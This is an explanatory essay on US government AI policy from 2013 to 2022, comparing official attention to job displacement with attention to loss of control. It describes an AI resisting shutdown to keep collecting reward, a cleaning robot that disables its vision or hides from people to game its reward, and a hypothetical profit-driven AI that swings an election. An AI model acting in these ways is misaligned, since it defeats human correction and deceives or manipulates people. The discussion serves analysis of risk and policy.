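# Job loss as the large AI risk that governments acknowledged before 2023

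## Two fears about AI and what governments did with each, 2013 to 2022

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) sped up around 2010, and within a few years governments had begun to publish documents about where the technology might lead. Between 2013 and 2022, officials in many countries treated job loss as a serious consequence of AI, but most gave little weight to the possibility that people might lose control of very advanced systems. Then in 2023 several governments started to talk publicly about catastrophe. Some people now see the earlier choice as a blunder, while others still think it was a reasonable response to what officials knew.

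### Labour displacement

Labour displacement is the loss of workers' jobs or tasks to machines. The worry is much older than computers. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) describes how William Lee invented a machine for knitting stockings in 1589 and asked Elizabeth I for a patent. She refused, saying the machine would take away her subjects' work and make them beggars.

A knitter or filing clerk displaced by a machine may soon find other work. Economists use a separate term, technological unemployment, for the lasting unemployment that results when machines replace labour faster than new work appears. A government can therefore expect a great deal of displacement and still doubt that mass unemployment will follow.

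In *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), a report from the Executive Office of the President, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated how many American jobs self-driving vehicles might threaten or substantially alter. The council started with about 3.7 million driving jobs and considered how much of the work in each occupation was something other than driving. Heavy-truck drivers mostly drive, so the council put 80 to 100 percent of their 1.7 million jobs at risk. The share was only 30 to 40 percent for school-bus drivers, who also have to look after the children. The total across all occupations was between 2.2 and 3.1 million jobs. The council did not subtract any new jobs from this total, and it warned that the change might take years or decades.

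Some job loss is ordinary. According to the same economists, shrinking and closing businesses destroy about 6 percent of American jobs every three months, and other businesses create slightly more. The economists worried about the speed of job losses, and about losses concentrated in a few occupations whose workers find it hard to move.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop advanced AI systems. People who feared it before 2023 were mostly thinking of machines that nobody had yet built, such as general AI (also called AGI) and superintelligence. General AI is at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is far more capable than people in nearly every field. Loss of control is one kind of catastrophic AI risk, which covers any way AI might cause deaths or damage on a very large scale,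 up to human extinction.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described one route to it in 2016, when the US government asked the public for comments on AI. His comment appears in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, a selection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the control of advanced AI. The problem, roughly, is that engineers train many AI systems by giving them a numerical reward for doing the right thing, and a system trained this way learns to act in whatever way brings in the most reward over time. If somebody switches it off halfway through a task, it collects no more reward, so a system clever enough to work that out has an incentive to stop people from reaching the switch. It needs only the reward and some ability to plan, not malice or consciousness.

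The owner of a housecleaning robot can stop it by taking out the battery. A system that plans better than its owners and runs equipment they depend on might be much harder to stop. Bostrom asked the government to fund research on what he called interruptibility, so that people could halt even a highly capable system in an emergency.

In 2016, an official could look up the number of truck drivers in a government table but had no comparable data on machines that resist being switched off. This difference in evidence shows in nearly everything that governments wrote about the two fears.

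### The sequence of events

- September 2013: Frey and Osborne put about 47 percent of US employment at high risk of computerisation (the Oxford estimate, for short). Their paper drew wide attention from the media and from policymakers.
- 2014: Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how machines might come to surpass people and what it would take to keep control of them. It became a bestseller and, in the view of the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at the university, helped to change how the world saw AI.
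- October and December 2016: the White House published a general report on AI and then a separate one on AI and jobs.
- 2017 to 2020: dozens of governments, Canada's and China's among the earliest, published national AI strategies, meaning plans for developing, using and governing AI. American officials updated their research plan in these years. In the *National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2019) they presented AI mainly as an opportunity, and recalled that a presidential order had told federal agencies, as its first directive, to put AI research high in their budgets.
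- November 2022: the company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that brought capable AI to a mass public within weeks.
- May 2023: hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of leading AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

The Oxford estimate and *Superintelligence* both came out of the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which Bostrom directed, according to the University of Oxford's *Keyword listing for 'Future'*. The programme helped to host the workshop on machines and employment that Frey and Osborne acknowledge at the front of their paper, where they also thank Bostrom for his suggestions. The institution's standing can therefore hardly explain why governments took up the jobs figure far more readily than the book.

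### The White House report of October 2016

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), called the 2016 White House report below, shows the different treatment of the two fears more plainly than any other document. The council coordinates science policy across the US federal government. The subcommittee that drafted the report had members from White House offices and from twenty departments and agencies, including the Department of Labor and the CIA.

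The White House heard about both fears in 2016. Its science office helped to run five public workshops between May and July, including one in Pittsburgh on safety and control and one in New York on social and economic effects. It also received 161 written comments, and MIRI's selection of them shows that respondents disagreed about superintelligence. The US Chamber of Commerce dismissed fears of rogue AI as a misunderstanding of what AI is. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence said that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, but it also wanted the government to fund AI safety research. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI thought that public money could help researchers to start early on building systems that share their users' values.

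The council knew what the fear was. On pages 7 and 8 it described how machines might design better machines, which would design better ones again, until people could no longer understand or control the result and were perhaps "extinct at worst". It then judged that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", mainly because it thought the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. General AI, in its view, was at least decades away. The covering letter put a number on this: machines with broad intelligence equal to a person's were "very unlikely" within 20 years. (In the letter that opened the December report, officials wrote only "unlikely". It would be unwise to read much into one adverb.)

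The council's recommendation on general AI was to watch for it. Under Recommendation 10, the subcommittee would monitor progress, report regularly to senior officials, and keep a list of milestones up to date. Recommendation 11 was to monitor progress in other countries, and Recommendation 12 was for industry to keep the government informed, including about milestones that companies expected to reach soon. Researchers at the workshops had suggested possible milestones, including a robot as capable as a person at the whole range of routine housecleaning and a single method that could do the work of several existing ones. Another was transfer learning, in which a machine trained on one task, such as translating English into Spanish, learns related tasks much faster.

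The council set no deadline for any of this and did not decide what the government should do if a milestone was reached. It warned that progress would become harder to monitor if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive.

The discussion of jobs, on page 29, takes up less than a page. The council expected AI to eliminate some jobs or lower their wages, especially jobs requiring low or medium skills, and thought the government would probably have to step in so that most people benefited. It wrote that the economic questions were important but that a separate White House working group would handle them best. Recommendation 15 called for a follow-on report by the end of the year on AI's effects on the job market and policy responses to them.

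The 2016 White House report has more pages on general AI than on labour displacement, but a separate report on jobs followed it, with nothing comparable on superintelligence. The jobs report came out on 20 December 2016, within its deadline. Staff from five White House offices, including the president's economic and domestic policy councils, wrote the report, which ran to more than forty pages. They recommended investing in AI, educating and training people for the jobs that would remain or appear, and helping workers who lost out, with measures such as stronger unemployment insurance and wage insurance. They also quoted the Oxford estimate as the top of a range that began at 9 percent, and the Oxford Martin School (2016) publicised the citation two days later.

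Still, the attention that governments gave to job loss can be exaggerated. The White House's December report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), appeared a month before President Obama left office, and it described the problem as one for the next administration and its successors. It allowed that AI might have no large new effects on the economy at all. It also treated the most extreme version of the jobs fear, in which AI removes most of the need for human labour, with much the same caution that the council had shown towards superintelligence. A box headed "The End of Work?" called this scenario speculative and said it was included to encourage discussion. In 2016 officials took seriously the displacement of workers on a scale that past experience made imaginable, such as millions of drivers and cashiers over a decade or two.

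### Safety in the ordinary sense

The council also addressed safety, in the sense of keeping present-day systems from doing harm. It wrote in the 2016 White House report's section on safety and control (pages 32 to 34) that nobody should deploy a system unless engineers can be justifiably confident that it is safe and controllable.

Much of the discussion comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had written with five colleagues that summer. Its running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because going straight through is quicker, or put a wet mop into an electrical outlet while trying a new way of mopping. If the robot is rewarded for an environment free of messes, it might switch off its own vision so that it finds none, or hide when people are around so that they cannot point out new ones.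 The council proposed making AI development more like the engineering of aircraft, bridges and power plants, and Recommendation 19 asked AI and safety professionals to work together to develop that kind of engineering for AI.

The hiding robot is similar to Bostrom's machine with its off switch. Both avoid human correction because it would reduce their reward, but they differ in how much they can do to prevent it. The council placed the household version under safety engineering and the large version under speculation. Much of the later argument was about whether that division was sound or artificial.

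The large version did get some official attention in NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, a companion document released with the October report. (NITRD is the federal programme that coordinates research on computing and networks.) One paragraph discusses systems that may eventually rewrite their own software substantially. To keep them safe, the plan calls for research that includes ways to confine a system during testing and to check whether its behaviour still matches its designers' original goals. This was a request for research, far from a policy, but it shows that the idea had reached people who drew up federal plans.

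MIRI had more reason than most to feel slighted by page 8, but it called the result "very promising". It was pleased that officials had acknowledged the debate at all and had recommended investment in research on longer-term capabilities. Even some people who had devoted their careers to superintelligence did not find the contrast as stark in 2016 as it seems in hindsight.

### What Obama told *Wired*

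On 12 October 2016, the date on the council's covering letter, the technology magazine *Wired* published a conversation about AI between Obama and Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. MIT News reported that the two had spoken at the White House for an issue Obama was guest-editing.

Obama himself brought up the economy, remarking that they had not said much about it and had to think through the economic implications. He said most people were not spending much time worrying about the singularity, the supposed point at which self-improving machines surpass human intelligence. In the passage that Boing Boing reprinted, he said they were worrying, "Well, is my job going to be replaced by a machine?"

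Obama was describing what was on voters' minds, though people often take his remark as a ranking of the two risks. A president may have good reasons to attend to public opinion, whatever he believes about the size of each danger.

He did speak about superintelligence elsewhere in the interview, in a part that MIRI quoted. He thought general AI was still a reasonably long way off, and he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. But he mentioned Elon Musk's concern about superintelligent machines and saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence was approaching. If such signs appeared over three decades or five, he said, "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and work out what to do. This is very close to the council's Recommendations 10 to 12, and it makes the same assumption that the warning would come early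 enough for somebody to use it.

People who look back on these years disagree about why officials focused on job loss. Officials may have ranked the risks sensibly on the evidence they had, or they may have chosen job loss because labour departments and retraining schemes already existed to deal with it, or because they thought voters cared about it. People also disagree about whether years of attention to jobs made governments slower to face catastrophic AI risk or gave them the staff and experience to act on it once they decided to.

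## The view that officials ranked the risks sensibly

The simplest explanation is that officials ranked the two risks according to the evidence they had. People who hold this view point out that automation was already under way in 2016 and that economists could measure it. The National Science and Technology Council cited a study of 17 countries in which robots had added about 0.4 percentage points a year to economic growth between 1993 and 2007. Nobody could measure loss of control in this way. On this view, a sensible government prepares for the changes it can already see, funds some research into the rest, and keeps watch.

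The Edinburgh AI researcher Alan Bundy, who reviewed the 2016 White House report a month after it appeared, thought the council had been wise to ignore the Singularity. In *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, Bundy (2017) called the successful systems of the day "idiot savants" because each was brilliant at one narrow task and useless for any other. He saw no sign that progress towards general AI would speed up. He was less satisfied with the council's treatment of jobs, because it had not discussed the possibility of a period of mass unemployment. He thought AI might well destroy jobs faster than new ones appeared, at least at first.

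### The argument in four steps

The council's case takes up one paragraph on page 8 and a forecast on the page before. In order, it runs:

1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. The right policies for the near and medium term are almost exactly the same whether or not the fear of superintelligence is justified.
3. The best way to build the capacity to deal with the distant risk is to work on the security, privacy and safety problems of present systems, while also funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.
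4. So superintelligence should have little impact on current policy and should not be its main driver.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. An official who does not know whether the fear is justified can assign a probability *p* that it is. To compare two policies, the official has to weigh how each would turn out if the fear is justified (with weight *p*) and if it is not (with weight 1 − *p*). If one policy is best in both cases, it is best for every value of *p*, so the official does not need to estimate *p*. If the best policy differs between the two cases, the choice depends on both *p* and the size of the possible loss. Even a small *p* can then change the decision when the loss is human extinction.

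Step 4 contains two conclusions, "not the main driver" and "little impact", and the second is much stronger. An argument that supports the first may not support the second, because a risk can fall well short of being the main driver of policy and still deserve a share of the budget.

### How far off general AI was

The council presented its forecast as the consensus of private-sector experts, but in a footnote to the same sentence it said that expert opinion ranged from 2030, only 14 years away, to centuries away. It also cited a survey of AI researchers, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which half the respondents thought general AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040. That result is just about compatible with the forecast of "at least decades". It is much harder to reconcile with the covering letter, where officials called general AI very unlikely within 20 years, or by 2036. A researcher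 in the middle of the survey could agree with the letter only by thinking general AI very unlikely by 2036 but 50 percent likely by 2040.

Officials had good reasons to discount such dates. The council recalled that in 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, and it took forty. One review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 found that most put general AI within the next 20 years. A broader review of technology forecasts found that those made more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than chance.

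This record is a reason to distrust both a survey that points to 2040 and, equally, a letter that rules out 2036. In the most recent surprises, moreover, AI had progressed faster than expected. On a well-known test of image recognition, the best AI system's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people, and the council acknowledged that the pace had surprised experts. The AI company DeepMind reminded the White House science office, OSTP, that after decades of work the strongest Go programs had still played like human amateurs. Then in 2016 DeepMind's own program beat the champion Lee Sedol.

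Still, "decades" was a fair summary of what most of the field thought. A group of AI specialists within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists, told OSTP that superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive. Bostrom himself wrote that current systems were nowhere near powerful enough to threaten society and might not be for decades. MIRI wrote in its submission that experts largely agreed that machines would eventually surpass people in general reasoning, but disagreed widely about when. The council's forecast was therefore reasonable as a best guess, but the evidence in its own footnotes didn't justify treating it as close to certain.

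The difference matters because research is slow. Researchers had told the council that major advances in computer science often take 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. If methods for controlling general AI take as long, a government that thinks general AI has an even chance of arriving by 2040 would need the basic ideas by about 2025. A government preparing for it to arrive by 2030 would have needed them by 2015.

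### What the two sides asked for

Ed Felten and Terah Lyons, the White House advisers who ran the consultation, released the public comments that September. The respondents included individuals, academics, non-profits and companies (Felten and Lyons, 2016). Because respondents chose to write in, the comments show the range of opinion better than they show how many people held each view.

The sceptics feared what governments might do if they took the alarm seriously. The US Chamber of Commerce told OSTP that existing laws already covered AI well and that misconceptions about the technology made reckless regulation more likely. The Niskanen Center, a libertarian group, asked officials to stop talking about doomsday. In *Public Interest Comment*, its analyst Hagemann (2016) wrote that such scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". He also called mass job loss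 "extremely speculative", but he accepted that some low-skilled jobs would disappear and supported unemployment insurance and retraining. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, likewise asked OSTP to dispel the myths that AI would cause mass unemployment and that it would wipe out humanity.

The scientific societies were more worried about safety than these groups were. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) did not want false fears to hold back research, but it asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could keep control of them. It gave high-speed financial trading as an example of a race that had already become dangerous. It also wanted the government to collect statistics on how AI affected work and wages.

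Even people who took superintelligence seriously asked the government for little. Bostrom told OSTP that regulating AI because of long-term fears would be "extremely premature and undesirable". He wanted the government to fund technical safety research and consult groups that already studied the long-term risks. Besides interruptibility, he listed three topics researchers could start on immediately: overseeing a system when people can check only a little of its work, preventing it from taking destructive shortcuts to its reward, and teaching it what people want by observing them. Goodfellow made a similar request for early public funding. Nate Soares, writing for MIRI, also advised against broad regulation.

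This is the best evidence for step 2. If the fear had led directly to drastic policies, the people who held it should have been asking for them, but they were not. MIRI even found the council's recommendations on general AI reasonable.

### Preparations that would have differed

Some respondents proposed measures that the council left out. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, told OSTP that at least 5 percent of AI funding should go to making systems safe, robust, understandable and faithful to human values. The federal government was spending about $1.2 billion on unclassified AI research in 2016, so 5 percent would have been roughly $60 million a year. The council recommended more long-term AI research but set no minimum for spending on safety.

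Kentaro Toyama of the University of Michigan proposed sorting computer systems by risk. Anyone using the riskier ones would need a licence, training and government oversight, and some systems would have to record every decision, as an aircraft's black box does. He wanted to prevent cases like one he imagined in 2032, involving a social media company whose AI has the single goal of maximising profit. The AI calculates that the company earns slightly more under one party's presidents, and that showing voters more posts from friends who support that party can swing an election, so it does this in five states. The council preferred to start from existing rules and adapt them where AI created a gap.

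Both proposals would have been useful even if superintelligence never came. Safety research also helps to make better cleaning robots and cars, and Toyama's company needs only a modest improvement on 2016 technology. So the council was partly right that the same policies suited both cases. But that is a reason to adopt the proposals, and the council instead used it as a reason to give superintelligence little weight, then chose a list of policies that included neither proposal.

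Pace is where the two cases really come apart. The council wanted AI to advance faster and recommended a steady increase in research money. It quoted Jason Furman, the president's chief economist, whose biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. That makes good sense if the main problem is slow productivity growth. If loss of control is a serious possibility, however, public money that speeds up capable systems and does little for safety leaves people with less time to prepare. Soares and the Future of Life Institute both wanted the government to encourage developers to cooperate, so that they would not cut corners in a race. (Not everyone who worried about the long term wanted less competition. OpenAI's comment warned that countries ahead in AI would be able to outsmart the United States.)

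How strongly the government would have had to believe in the danger to justify $60 million a year depends on the size of the loss and how far research would reduce the chance of it. If a disaster cost as much as the world produced in a year, about $75 trillion in 2016, the research would cover its cost if each year's spending lowered the probability of disaster by about one in a million.

Hagemann would not have accepted this calculation. He cited the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which can be quantified, and uncertainty, which cannot, and he classed runaway AI as uncertainty. On this view the one-in-a-million figure is made up, and someone who makes up such figures could justify spending on almost anything if the possible loss is large enough. This is a strong objection to expensive or harmful measures but a much weaker one to a modest research programme, because the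 probability may be above zero even if no one can estimate it reliably. The council itself thought prudence required "some attention" to the possibility, which leaves open how much.

### The workshop at Carnegie Mellon

Step 3, that work on present problems is the best preparation, had support from researchers who cared about safety. One attendee with a strong interest in long-term risk published notes on the Pittsburgh workshop, which the White House and Carnegie Mellon University held on 27 and 28 June 2016. The attendee warned that the notes leave out most of the routine material, and so make superintelligence seem a bigger topic than it was.

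According to these notes, Dario Amodei, then at Google, thought the public paid too much attention to general AI and superintelligence. He saw the long-term dangers as "extreme versions of accident risk" and believed it was too early to work on them directly. He said anyone who wanted to deal with them should start with safety in current systems. The hiding robot in his paper is an example of a fault that engineers can study now.

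Andrew Critch of MIRI gave a reason for doubt in his written comment, part of which MIRI reprinted. He wrote that machine-learning researchers often build something first and see what happens, and that he did not want anybody to develop superintelligent machines that way. Presumably the makers of a cleaning robot can repair it and try again if it fails, while the makers of a far more capable system might not get a second attempt. Critch wanted researchers to think like computer security teams, which spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems.

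The council reported that another speaker, Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, argued that the most effective way to avoid unintended results was to make a long list of bad outcomes and test for each one. This can work well for a car, but it catches only the failures that somebody has thought of, and Critch was worried about machines that would find unforeseen ways around their constraints. Even so, Critch's remedy came from the existing field of computer security, so he was partly agreeing with step 3. Present work on security and accidents probably builds some of the capacity that people would need, but it is harder to see how better privacy rules would help anyone to stop a superintelligence.

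The attendee's notes also suggest that officials had another reason for avoiding the subject. Felten, who had the idea for the workshop and co-chaired the subcommittee that drafted the October report, thought neither "robot apocalypses" nor "mass unemployment" likely. Much of the worry in the room was about how the public would react. Moore said that AI could soon save many lives but that a single accident might frighten people into freezing research. Andrew Grotto, who directed cybersecurity policy at the National Security Council, compared AI with genetically modified crops. He said Europeans had rejected the crops in the 1990s, ignoring the benefits, because a few health incidents destroyed their trust. In the discussion afterwards, someone added that farmers had also feared for their livelihoods and that automation could provoke the same reaction.

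The audience was amused when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft called superintelligence the elephant in the room. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute explained how a machine whose values differed even slightly from people's might do great harm, and nobody asked him about it in the panel that followed. The attendee had expected a more divided debate and came away thinking that hardly anyone there knew the research on controlling advanced AI. The attendee formed this impression from about a dozen conversations in a room of 70 to 100 people, and had a stake in the matter.

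If the notes are right, officials did not rank the risks on the evidence alone. Those who thought that talk of superintelligence could lose the field its funding had a motive to play down the danger, however likely they thought it was. That motive does not make their forecast wrong, and Felten seems to have been sincere. But the more people avoid a subject for fear of a backlash, the less we can infer from their silence about how they rank it. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who thought the danger was exaggerated, welcomed the calmer tone. In a reply printed with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016), he wrote that the White House report had eased his concern about how the media misrepresented Bostrom's work.

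### Hibbard's criticism

Bill Hibbard, a University of Wisconsin–Madison scientist who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, suspected that officials had deliberately softened their language. The council had written that many people compared the promise of AI to the effects of mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) thought a better comparison was the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He guessed that the very smart people at OSTP knew this and did not want to alarm anyone.

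He reasoned that because the mind has a physical basis, engineers would eventually build minds as good as ours and then better ones. Human brains, he thought, are roughly equal in intelligence, but artificial ones would vary as much as buildings and ships do. People with money would buy larger ones and use them to make more money, until a few minds were so far ahead that ordinary people could not follow the language they used to discuss policy. Long before that, children would learn to talk by talking with machines, and the companies that owned the machines would be able to manipulate the children.

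Hibbard thought the council's low estimate of AI had led it to give weak advice. The council recommended some openness about automated decisions in federally funded programmes. Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and methods of every advanced AI system, and he wanted a government effort to detect hidden ones, like the efforts to detect nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In his earlier comment to OSTP, he had explained that investigators could look for the large amounts of energy, computer chips and network capacity that a powerful system uses. A government that took loss of control seriously would have wanted to develop such methods early.

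The best reply to Hibbard is that he showed where the technology might end up but gave no date. Everything he wrote about the brain could be true even if general AI were a century away. Bundy read the same report in the same month and saw only narrow systems and little progress beyond them. In 2016, a rule covering every advanced system would mostly have applied to things like search engines and translation software. The Center for Data Innovation also doubted that disclosure would help, because few people could understand the code and a system that keeps learning keeps changing.

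This reply is a good argument against an immediate duty to disclose everything, but a weaker one against the rest of the case. Investigators need time to learn how to find hidden systems, and they could have begun with a small research project. Hibbard's worry about manipulation did not depend on superintelligence, since Toyama had reached much the same worry by extrapolating from what social media companies could already do.

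### The forecast seen from 2026

By December 2026 AI has advanced much faster than the council expected. General-purpose language models now translate, write poetry and software, and prove new theorems, all using broadly the same method. That meets two of the milestones from the workshops, transfer learning and the single method, though the housecleaning robot has proved harder.

The forecast has ten years left to run. Whether today's models already count as general AI depends on how strictly one reads "the full range of cognitive tasks", but few people would now call its arrival by 2036 very unlikely. That alone does not make the 2016 judgement unreasonable, since unlikely things sometimes happen and the officials had only the evidence available then. The more serious complaint is still that the covering letter expressed more confidence than the council's own evidence justified.

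AI progress has weakened the case for watching and waiting more than it has weakened the forecast. Obama had said that people would see general AI coming over three to five decades. Two of the three suggested milestones were reached within about one decade, and safety research or detection work funded in 2017 would have had most of that decade to produce results.

None of this proves that the fear was correct. A machine can become very capable and remain under control, and faster progress only means that people need to know how to control it sooner. It also does not follow that the government should have regulated general AI in 2016. Bostrom and Soares, who had thought about the danger for longer than most officials, advised against it, and lawmakers would have been writing rules for machines whose design nobody yet knew.

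## The view that job loss won because government was already built to handle it

Some people explain the attention to job loss by the way government was organised. In 2016 the US government had a Department of Labor, a bureau that counted truck drivers, and laws on training and unemployment insurance. It had nothing comparable for machines that might escape human control. On this view, officials took up job loss because there was already a department, a profession and a set of policies for dealing with it, and they would have done so whichever risk was larger.

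If officials were ranking risks on the evidence, better evidence about loss of control should have changed what they did. But if the organisation of government mattered more, such evidence would have had little effect until some office had the job of acting on it.

### Problem ownership and policy windows

In *The Culture of Public Problems*, the sociologist Joseph Gusfield (1981) used drink-driving to explain what he called the ownership of public problems. The owner of a problem is whoever has the standing to define it and say who should deal with it. Drunk drivers had been killing people for decades, but according to The Communication Initiative, a network for people who work on communication and development, hardly anybody identified drink-driving as a major social problem before the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving appeared in early 1981. The definition matters because one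 could blame the same deaths on unsafe cars, a lack of late buses or irresponsible drivers, and each diagnosis makes a different office responsible.

The political scientist John Kingdon offered a broader account in 1984, which *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) applied to American AI policy. Kingdon thought that problems, policies and politics develop more or less separately. Officials notice a problem, often because of a striking number or event. Specialists meanwhile work on solutions, sometimes for years, and keep the ones that look workable and acceptable. Politics, meaning the public mood, interest groups and who holds office, changes on its own timetable. A proposal reaches the agenda when somebody joins all three during a temporary opportunity that political scientists call a policy window.

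Wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when a displaced worker has to take a job at lower pay, is a good example. The losses had been measured. Experienced workers who start again earn at least 10 percent less on average, and those with more than 20 years in their old job earn nearly a quarter less. Obama had already proposed, in January 2016, to replace up to half of the lost wages. White House economists put the same proposal forward as a response to AI in their jobs report that December, a month before he left office.

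### Who sat on the subcommittee

The National Science and Technology Council subcommittee that drafted the October report included members from the Departments of Labor, Education and the Treasury and from the Social Security Administration. It also included White House offices such as the Council of Economic Advisers, the National Economic Council and the Domestic Policy Council. All of these agencies and offices had dealt with employment, incomes or skills long before anyone asked them about AI.

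For loss of control, the closest thing to a duty was the subcommittee's task of watching for milestones toward general AI, and nobody was responsible for acting on what it saw. The Department of Defense was responsible for its own weapons and the Department of Transportation for cars and aircraft. The CIA, the National Security Agency and the National Security Council also had seats, so the subcommittee included people who were used to thinking about rare disasters, but they had not been assigned to think about loss of control.

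Officials could write at length about AI safety in transport, where agencies already had authority over the machines. The council spent about five pages on self-driving cars and drones. A new Federal Aviation Administration rule limited drones under 55 pounds to flying in daylight, no higher than 400 feet and within sight of a licensed operator. In September the Department of Transportation had published guidance with a 15-point safety assessment for makers of highly automated vehicles. The council preferred to start from existing rules, which suited transport because its agencies already had them, but no such rules existed for general AI.

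This comparison has limits. Drones were already flying in 2016, and the aviation agency expected more than 600,000 on its commercial register by the following August, so officials who looked only at the evidence would also have paid attention to drones. Labour departments raise the same difficulty. They exist because unemployment ruined many lives before there were computers. If an earlier generation built its institutions around risks it had good reason to fear, then officials who follow those institutions are also indirectly following the evidence.

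Schiff coded more than 4,100 paragraphs in 63 federal documents on AI from 2016 to 2020. Workforce and education came up as a problem in 49 of them. The public warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared, despite their press coverage. Schiff suggests that agencies interpreted broad commitments through their usual norms and tools. The road-safety agency, for instance, was comfortable dealing with crashes and the cybersecurity of self-driving cars but had no obvious way to address inequality.

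This roughly fits the institutional explanation, although Schiff did all the coding himself and makes the point tentatively. The figure of 49 also doesn't measure concern about job loss alone, because much of what officials wrote about the workforce was about a shortage of people with the skills to build AI.

### What the economists brought

Jason Furman chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, a small White House office staffed largely by academic economists. In the Miller Center's *Jason Furman Oral History, interview 1*, he recalled first joining it in 1996 as a graduate student who planned to stay a year. He worked on the budget, taxes, labour markets and climate change, and enjoyed explaining economics to White House colleagues who were not economists. In 2016, the council's economists worked alongside the people who decided what the government would publish. Researchers who worried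 about superintelligence had no such office, though they could send in a comment or speak at a workshop.

Furman spoke at the New York University workshop on the social and economic effects of AI on 7 July 2016. According to the Washington Examiner's *Obama adviser warns that robots could worsen inequality* (2016), he rejected both very pessimistic and highly optimistic forecasts, and said that labour markets could adjust when technology made some work obsolete. But he added that similar changes had increased inequality in the past, and that without the right policies they might push some people out of the workforce.

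The productivity figures led him to worry that there was not enough AI. He said the country had seen a decade of substantial innovation in robotics and AI but would need a much faster pace to raise productivity growth noticeably. He repeated the complaint to reporters in December, according to GeekWire. CIO reported that he also questioned forecasts that automation would replace half of all jobs, at a conference held by the chip company Nvidia.

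Furman, the White House's chief economist, wanted more automation and distrusted the most frightening estimates, so it is a little odd to describe the White House as gripped by fear of job loss. He and his colleagues did have a settled way of describing the problem, and Gusfield's idea is helpful here. In a passage of his July speech that the White House reprinted in December, Furman treated the danger as workers lacking the skills for the good jobs automation created, or failing to find those jobs. He denied that automation would make most people unemployable.

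If that is the problem, the remedies are training and help with job searches, which governments already provide. If the problem were a permanent shortage of work, they might need something like a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Furman opposed replacing the existing safety net with one, saying that such a policy started from "giving up on the possibility of workers' remaining employed". He may well have been right about the economics, but whether or not he was, his definition described a problem that existing departments could handle.

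### Why retraining was easy to propose

Terah Lyons, who co-wrote the December report, described its origins in Nextgov's *This is the Job-Killer the Trump Team Should Worry About*. She said that officials working on the October report realised that automation and its effect on labour needed more concerted thought. They intended the second report as "a sort of layup", an easy shot set up for the next administration. The five officials who signed it were Furman, the heads of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, the president's science adviser and the chief technology officer.

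Much of what the officials recommended predated the government's interest in AI. For their first strategy, investing in AI, they mostly referred to the research plan published in October. The second, education and training, included two free years of community college, which Obama had proposed in January 2015, and more apprenticeships, which he had called for in 2014. The third, helping workers, included a higher minimum wage, wider overtime pay and stronger unions. The officials wrote that most of the measures would be important regardless of AI.

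Measures that are useful whether or not a forecast comes true are a sensible choice under uncertainty, and the officials had said plainly that they could not make specific predictions, though a cynic would say that they had attached their existing wish list to a fashionable subject. The contrast with October is harder to defend. The council had then used the same kind of reasoning to give superintelligence little weight, but nobody suggested in December that job loss should have little impact on policy because free college was worthwhile anyway.

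Retraining also had a price. The main federal training law had a budget of about $3 billion and paid for the training of about 175,000 people a year. The White House worked out what would happen if the United States spent the same share of its economy on this as Germany did:

- The budget would rise six-fold, from $3 billion to $18 billion a year.
- Training one person costs about $6,000.
- The extra $15 billion would therefore train 2.5 million more people every year.

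That is close to the economists' estimate of how many jobs self-driving vehicles might threaten or alter. The White House could also compare US spending with that of other rich countries. In 2014, members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) spent an average of 0.6 percent of national income on training and similar programmes, while the United States spent 0.1 percent.

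Nobody could do a calculation like this for loss of control, because nobody knew how much safety a million dollars would buy. Still, the safety minimum that the Future of Life Institute had proposed would have cost only about $60 million a year. The extra money for training came to 250 times as much, so the cost can hardly be why officials left the safety minimum out. A more likely reason is that the Department of Labor was there to run a larger training programme, and no department would have counted the safety money as its own. (It is also true that an administration with a month left can recommend spending $15 billion without having to find it.)

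But having a department was not enough. Schiff found calls for better skills throughout the 63 documents, but very few for safety net reforms or redistributive taxes. The government had long experience with both unemployment insurance and taxation, so a lack of tools cannot explain the difference. Schiff's explanation is that training fitted American political values, which redistribution strained. The December report went unusually far on unemployment insurance, proposing up to 52 extra weeks of benefits in states with high unemployment or rapid job losses.

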